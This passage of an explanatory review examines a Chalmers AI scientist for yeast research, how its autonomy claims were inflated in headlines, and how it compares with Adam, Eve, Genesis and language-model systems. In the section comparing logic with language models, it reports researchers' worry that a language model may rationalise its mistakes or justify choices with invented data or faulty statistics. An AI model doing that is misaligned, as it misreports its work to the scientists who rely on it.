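Deliberate misuse needs different safeguards. Turner argues that operational safety differs from biosecurity, since an experiment can be safe for laboratory staff and still help someone make something dangerous. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) places the greatest risk of misuse in the combination of capable agents and laboratories that people can operate remotely. The Chalmers system offers little opportunity for misuse as long as it feeds nutrients to a harmless yeast strain. If its owners added other organisms and let outsiders order experiments, an agent that checked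 only chemical hazards would not be enough.

### How the claims of autonomy grew

The title of the original June 2025 preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, is bolder than its abstract. The researchers wrote that they used language models to "automate parts of experimental design" within a "user-defined hypothesis space", and they called the refinement of hypotheses from new data a "proof-of-concept". In the thesis later that year, Brunnsåker described the autonomy of such systems as "limited".

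In the journal article, the researchers make the stronger claim about intellectual input, but they concede in the same sentence that the workflow is "not fully automated". They add that better software for scheduling the tasks could make it "truly autonomous".

The university's announcement was less restrained. Wik's headline says the AI scientist makes discoveries "autonomously", although the opening paragraph mentions "minimal human intervention". The Swedish headline goes further, saying that an autonomous AI "sköter forskningen själv" (runs the research itself). Evertiq's headline makes a similar claim, and the German-language trade site Bionity uses "eigenständig" ("independently") in *KI-Wissenschaftler stellt eigenständig biologische Hypothesen auf und testet sie im Labor*. Neither Wik nor Evertiq mentions that a person reviewed every plan. The main findings had been public since 2025,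 so the stronger wording probably reflects a change in presentation more than in the system.

Tiukova's comparison with self-driving cars, which Wik reports, describes the system better than the headlines do. A driverless taxi also works only in an area its operator has prepared, and people still clean and charge it. But the Chalmers system needs a person to approve each run, while the taxi doesn't need approval for each trip. It would be fair to call the study largely automated, within limits that people set.

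### What is left for scientists?

King and Tiukova expect that, for now, such systems will augment scientists by taking over more of the routine cycle of proposing and testing hypotheses. King told Wik that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ensuring ethical oversight. People can keep that oversight while the system automates the safety review, because checking a dose against a database is a much narrower task than deciding whether a line of research is acceptable.

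Once the setup was complete in this study, the programs produced the hypotheses, while people mixed solutions and carried files. In the thesis, Brunnsåker instead envisages machines handling data and experiments while humans concentrate on creativity and interpretation. Better robotics would remove people's manual chores, but it wouldn't by itself give scientists more creative or interpretive work.

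Brunnsåker also warns that early-career researchers may lose chances to learn hands-on and think critically as machines take over hypothesis generation and analysis. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* recommends that laboratories decide which tasks they should not automate, even if automating them would be more efficient. It compares this to teaching children to write by hand although typing is faster. A laboratory might, for example, have students design their own controls before they see the ones the system chose.

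*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. The Chalmers database already contains such a record. The system could list its twenty highest-ranked hypotheses for a yeast biologist to choose from, which would take a few minutes per experiment and might well improve on the current ranking.

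## How does it compare with earlier robot scientists and other AI scientists?

Ross King's groups have built robot scientists since the early 2000s, and all of them have worked with yeast. The Chalmers system has far more hypotheses to choose from than Adam had, and it measures metabolites, which neither Adam nor Eve did in their original studies. But several of its predecessors chose their experiments more carefully, and some used the results to revise a model, which the Chalmers system doesn't do.

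### Adam and the robot before it

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) described a robot that investigated how yeast makes the aromatic amino acids. Its software contained a logical model of the process that was missing some of the links between genes and enzymes. The robot grew deletion strains with various nutrients, and the software used the results to rule out wrong links. The software chose experiments that were likely to narrow down the possibilities at the lowest cost. This cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

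Sverchkov and Craven (2017) note in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* that the software also updated its model without human intervention. That was unusual. Among the methods they reviewed, they found only two cases in which researchers had run the recommended experiments and gained new knowledge from them.

The 2004 robot rediscovered links that biologists already knew, so its makers could check the answers. Adam, which started work at the end of 2005, looked for unknown links. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but had not identified the genes for them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam's software searched for these genes. It looked up the gene for the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated each match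 as a hypothesis. The software then used its logical model of yeast metabolism to work out which nutrients should affect a strain without the matching gene.

Adam grew the deletion strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without the nutrient. The Chalmers experiments have much the same layout, with a stressor in place of the gene deletion.

Adam's software produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People verified three of the 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature, so the other three rest on Adam's data alone. The success rate isn't directly comparable with the three correct predictions out of nine at Chalmers, because a prediction that a supplement will raise resistance can easily be right by luck, whereas a randomly chosen gene almost never codes for a particular enzyme. Adam's results are therefore much better evidence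 that its hypotheses were worth testing.

Both of these robots relied on abduction, which infers a particular fact that would explain an observation. If yeast needs sugar to thrive, and a culture is thriving in an unknown liquid, abduction suggests that the liquid contains sugar. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* and point out that the general statement is false, because baker's yeast can also grow on ethanol. An abductive conclusion can therefore be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. The Chalmers rule search instead uses induction, which looks for general patterns in many facts.

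Adam made a mistake of this kind. After tests with 11 metabolites, its software concluded that the gene YIL033C codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. But the gene codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and that role could also explain the growth results. Adam's model didn't include that form of regulation, so the software couldn't generate this explanation.

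People set the boundaries of Adam's work too. According to the University of Cambridge's article *Rusty C3PO*, two biologists helped to build Adam's model of metabolism, designed the basic format of the experiments and later worked out why human scientists had missed the genes.

### Eve and the search for drugs

Eve, whose instruments now grow the yeast for the Chalmers system, was originally a drug-screening robot. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (2015), Williams, Bilsland and colleagues replaced an essential yeast enzyme, DHFR, with the version from a malaria parasite in some strains and the human version in another. A promising drug should slow the growth of the strains with the parasite's enzyme but not the strain with the human enzyme.

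Eve could use earlier results to choose which compounds to test next. The researchers gave its software results for 4,800 compounds from a library of about 14,400, and the software used regression to estimate how a compound's structure affects its activity. The software then chose 96 more compounds, and Eve tested each at six concentrations with eight replicates. The results went back into the regression, and the cycle ran three times.

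The software looked for compounds with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. Suppose one compound has a predicted activity of 0.6, give or take 0.05, and another 0.5, give or take 0.3. If the score is the sum of the predicted activity and its uncertainty, the second compound scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.65. It is the better one to test because it has a better chance of being exceptional and its result would improve the regression more. The Chalmers system ranks hypotheses by their weight and does not consider uncertainty.

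Eve made its most striking finding in that study without this learning, by screening a library of about 1,600 approved drugs one after another. It found that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, inhibited the malaria enzyme at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to inhibit the human one. The evidence that intelligent selection saves money came mostly from simulations in which Williams and colleagues replayed recorded screening data. For Eve's small library, the best strategy was to test between a third and a half of the compounds.

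### The 2019 study that revised a model

In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning*, Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019) came closer to what the Chalmers loop lacks. They used Eve to study the diauxic shift, yeast's switch from fermenting glucose to consuming the ethanol it has made. Their model combined a network of genes that regulate one another with a map of metabolic reactions, so it could predict how a strain missing a given gene would grow.

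One of their programs ran the model in both directions. It predicted each gene's activity from the model, then estimated the activity that would best explain the measured growth. If the first estimate has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the second has μ₂ and σ₂, the disagreement between them is

D = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / 2σ₂² − ½

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for two bell curves. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 when their means are 1 and 1.5, and 2 when their means are 1 and 2. The program selected the genes with the largest divergences because the model was probably most wrong about those.

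Eve ran 80 experiments chosen by this program and a second one, and another 80 on randomly chosen regulatory genes. The researchers used each set to revise a separate copy of the model. Both copies predicted the growth of 281 test strains better than the unrevised model did. Eve then grew 81 strains on which the two copies disagreed most, and the copy revised with the programs' experiments was significantly more accurate. This is direct laboratory evidence that choosing experiments to improve a model works better than choosing at random, though it comes from a single comparison.

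The paper reports that the final model had 92 more genes and 1,048 more interactions than the one from the literature. These additions must have come from the first of the three cycles, which used published data, because the step that used Eve's results could only remove interactions. The third cycle compared the two copies of the model without revising them, so new experiments led to only one revision. Coutant and colleagues also describe the cycles as semi-automated, and less automated than Adam's.

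Still, the experiments made the model measurably better at predicting new ones. Nothing in the Chalmers study plays that part.

### Genesis and an uncharacterised gene

King's group is building Genesis at Chalmers to revise models on a much larger scale. The group plans to have 1,000 bioreactors, tiny vessels in which software can set the growing conditions. The 2024 paper *Genesis* reported 12 working ones. The next steps were to build a unit of 48, then 21 such units. In a February 2026 version of their chapter, Gower and colleagues wrote that they were still building the machine.

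The Chalmers AI scientist uses some of the technology developed for Genesis, including AutonoMS, so it is partly a trial of the larger machine's components. Genesis is eventually meant to make about 10,000 metabolite measurements a day, ten times as many as were made in the whole Chalmers study. It is also meant to run 1,000 cycles a day and use the results to improve a logical model of yeast metabolism. The overall target varies by publication, from a hundredfold cost benefit over a human scientist in the 2024 paper to a thousandfold gain in efficiency in the later chapter.

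A smaller study from March 2026 shows how hard the modelling will be. Bjurström and colleagues studied YGR067C, one of about 880 yeast genes whose function is unknown. The researchers, rather than a program, proposed that it controls genes for respiration, partly because its protein resembles a known regulator. Eve grew a strain without the gene, and the researchers measured the strain's growth, metabolites and gene activity.

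The researchers also made predictions with two models of yeast metabolism. Neither model contains YGR067C, so they imitated its loss by removing 5 to 12 random reactions from the respiratory pathways, and repeated this 500 times. One model correctly predicted the direction of change for about a fifth of the genes it covered, and the other, which uses formal logic, did so for 2%.

A plain list of respiratory genes did better. Many of these genes were less active in the strain without YGR067C while glucose was still available, which suggests that YGR067C helps prepare yeast to consume ethanol. The researchers call this causal link provisional because they didn't restore YGR067C to see whether the effect disappeared.

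The study slightly weakens the case for explicit models. An AI scientist that revises a model learns more from each experiment only if the model can represent what the experiment changes. The Chalmers system avoids this difficulty by testing simpler hypotheses. A correlation between a trait and an amino acid can suggest an experiment even when nobody understands the mechanism.

### What the Chalmers system adds

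The Chalmers AI scientist's 1,933 hypotheses cover many stressors and sixteen amino acids, whereas Adam had 20 hypotheses of one kind. Metabolomics is probably the more important gain, because it can show whether a supplement accumulated. Adam could only infer from growth that a nutrient had done what its model predicted.

The flexible planning has made less difference so far, since a fixed design like Adam's would probably have been enough for these experiments.

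### Other AI scientists that use language models

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and agents based on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. People did the laboratory work, such as testing its suggestions for using existing drugs against leukaemia cells and for treating liver scarring. Scientists can give the system feedback, but these tests mainly checked its proposals and did not form an automatic loop. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) reasonably classes it as a tool for collaboration between people and AI.

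Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, made more use of results. It proposed experiments, analysed the data and decided what to test next, while people did the lab work. Its agents searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed drugs that might help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After analysing the results, Robin proposed a follow-up measurement of gene activity and a second set of drugs, including ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. Ripasudil improved the clearing of debris in cultured cells.

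The GPT-5 project at Ginkgo Bioworks automated more of both. It aimed to make protein more cheaply in a cell-free mixture, which contains a cell's protein-making machinery but no living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by about 40%. People still handled reagents and improved the protocols.

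That is far more feedback than in the Chalmers study, but the task was different, because a cheaper mixture is a success whether or not anyone knows why it works. In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) conclude that agents are most efficient when people can check the result against a criterion set in advance. Cost per gram is an ideal criterion. An explanation of what happens inside a cell is harder to check in this way.

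The table compares the systems on the same points.

| System | Source of hypotheses | Bench work | Main measurements | Extent of testing | What the results changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | gene sequences, logical model | robots | growth | 20 hypotheses | model of metabolism |
| Eve, 2015 | regression on chemical structure | robots | growth of engineered yeast | three learning rounds | the regression |
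| Diauxic shift, 2019 | model and published data | robots | growth, glucose | 80 chosen and 80 random experiments, then 81 to compare | model of gene regulation |
| YGR067C, 2026 | researchers | robots and people | growth, gene activity, metabolites | one gene | the researchers' hypothesis |
| Chalmers AI scientist | database rules, regression | mostly robots | growth, metabolites | eight new experiments, one of them a follow-up | one new hypothesis, stored data |
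| AI co-scientist | language model | people | varied by project | separate tests of proposals | no automatic update |
| Robin | language model | people | clearing of debris, gene activity | two sets of drugs and a follow-up | later proposals |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | language model | mostly robots | protein yield | six rounds | later mixtures |

### Formal logic or a language model?

Adam's mistake about YIL033C is a good argument for using logic, because the researchers could look at the model, see that it lacked a form of regulation and understand why the software had reached the wrong conclusion. People can ask a language model to explain a mistake, but Gower and colleagues warn that the explanation may be a rationalisation. They worry most about using language models to judge between theories, because a model might justify its choice with invented data or faulty statistics.

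They also see an advantage in narrow systems. Adam's designers left many known facts out of its model, but in return the robot could test every hypothesis. A language model can easily suggest an experiment that needs equipment the laboratory doesn't have.

But hypotheses with traceable logic can still be wrong, as the Chalmers prediction about lysine and sucrose was, so only experiments can show whether they are right.

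Logic also becomes slow as models grow. The 2004 robot generated its hypotheses by logic alone. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 paper on Adam, that method was too inefficient for the whole of yeast metabolism, so Adam's software compared gene sequences instead. Tie and colleagues argue more broadly that early symbolic systems had brittle representations of knowledge, generalised poorly and couldn't connect to real experiments. The first two points are fair, but Adam is a clear exception to the third.

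The strongest argument for language models is that they can use knowledge nobody has put into a database. Robin could connect a glaucoma drug with a different eye disease because both appear in the literature. A logic program can only combine the terms its designers give it. If it has no term for acidity, it cannot propose acidity as the explanation for a result, while a language model may suggest it at once. *Genesis* overstates this advantage when it says that language models solve the problem of inventing new terms, because a new term is useful only if it refers to something real.

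Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Biologists* that a language-model agent's choices draw on knowledge people have already documented. An agent that relies on the literature could therefore miss links like those the Chalmers regression finds. They also point out that agents are still unreliable on realistic analysis tasks in independent tests.

The two approaches also work well together. Coscientist, a chemistry system based on GPT-4, used database searches to ground the language model's plans, and its makers judged its performance by explicit criteria instead of asking the model. The Chalmers system doesn't let GPT-4o make the judgement that Gower and colleagues consider riskiest, but it also never uses what GPT-4o might know about yeast to propose a hypothesis.

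No published study appears to have used both logic and a language model to generate hypotheses for the same problem and tested both sets in one laboratory. The existing results can't show which method works better, because finding a leukaemia drug, making a protein more cheaply and identifying a yeast interaction differ too much in difficulty.

The 2019 study suggests a way to run such a test with fewer experiments. A language model could predict the effect of each supplement in the Chalmers list without seeing the rule behind the hypothesis, and the robots would test only the pairs where its prediction differs from the hypothesis. With 30 clear results, one method would have to be right at least 21 times for a statistically significant difference. Six of the eight new Chalmers experiments gave a significant interaction. At that rate, 30 clear results would take about 40 plates, or just over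 a month of continuous growing in Eve.
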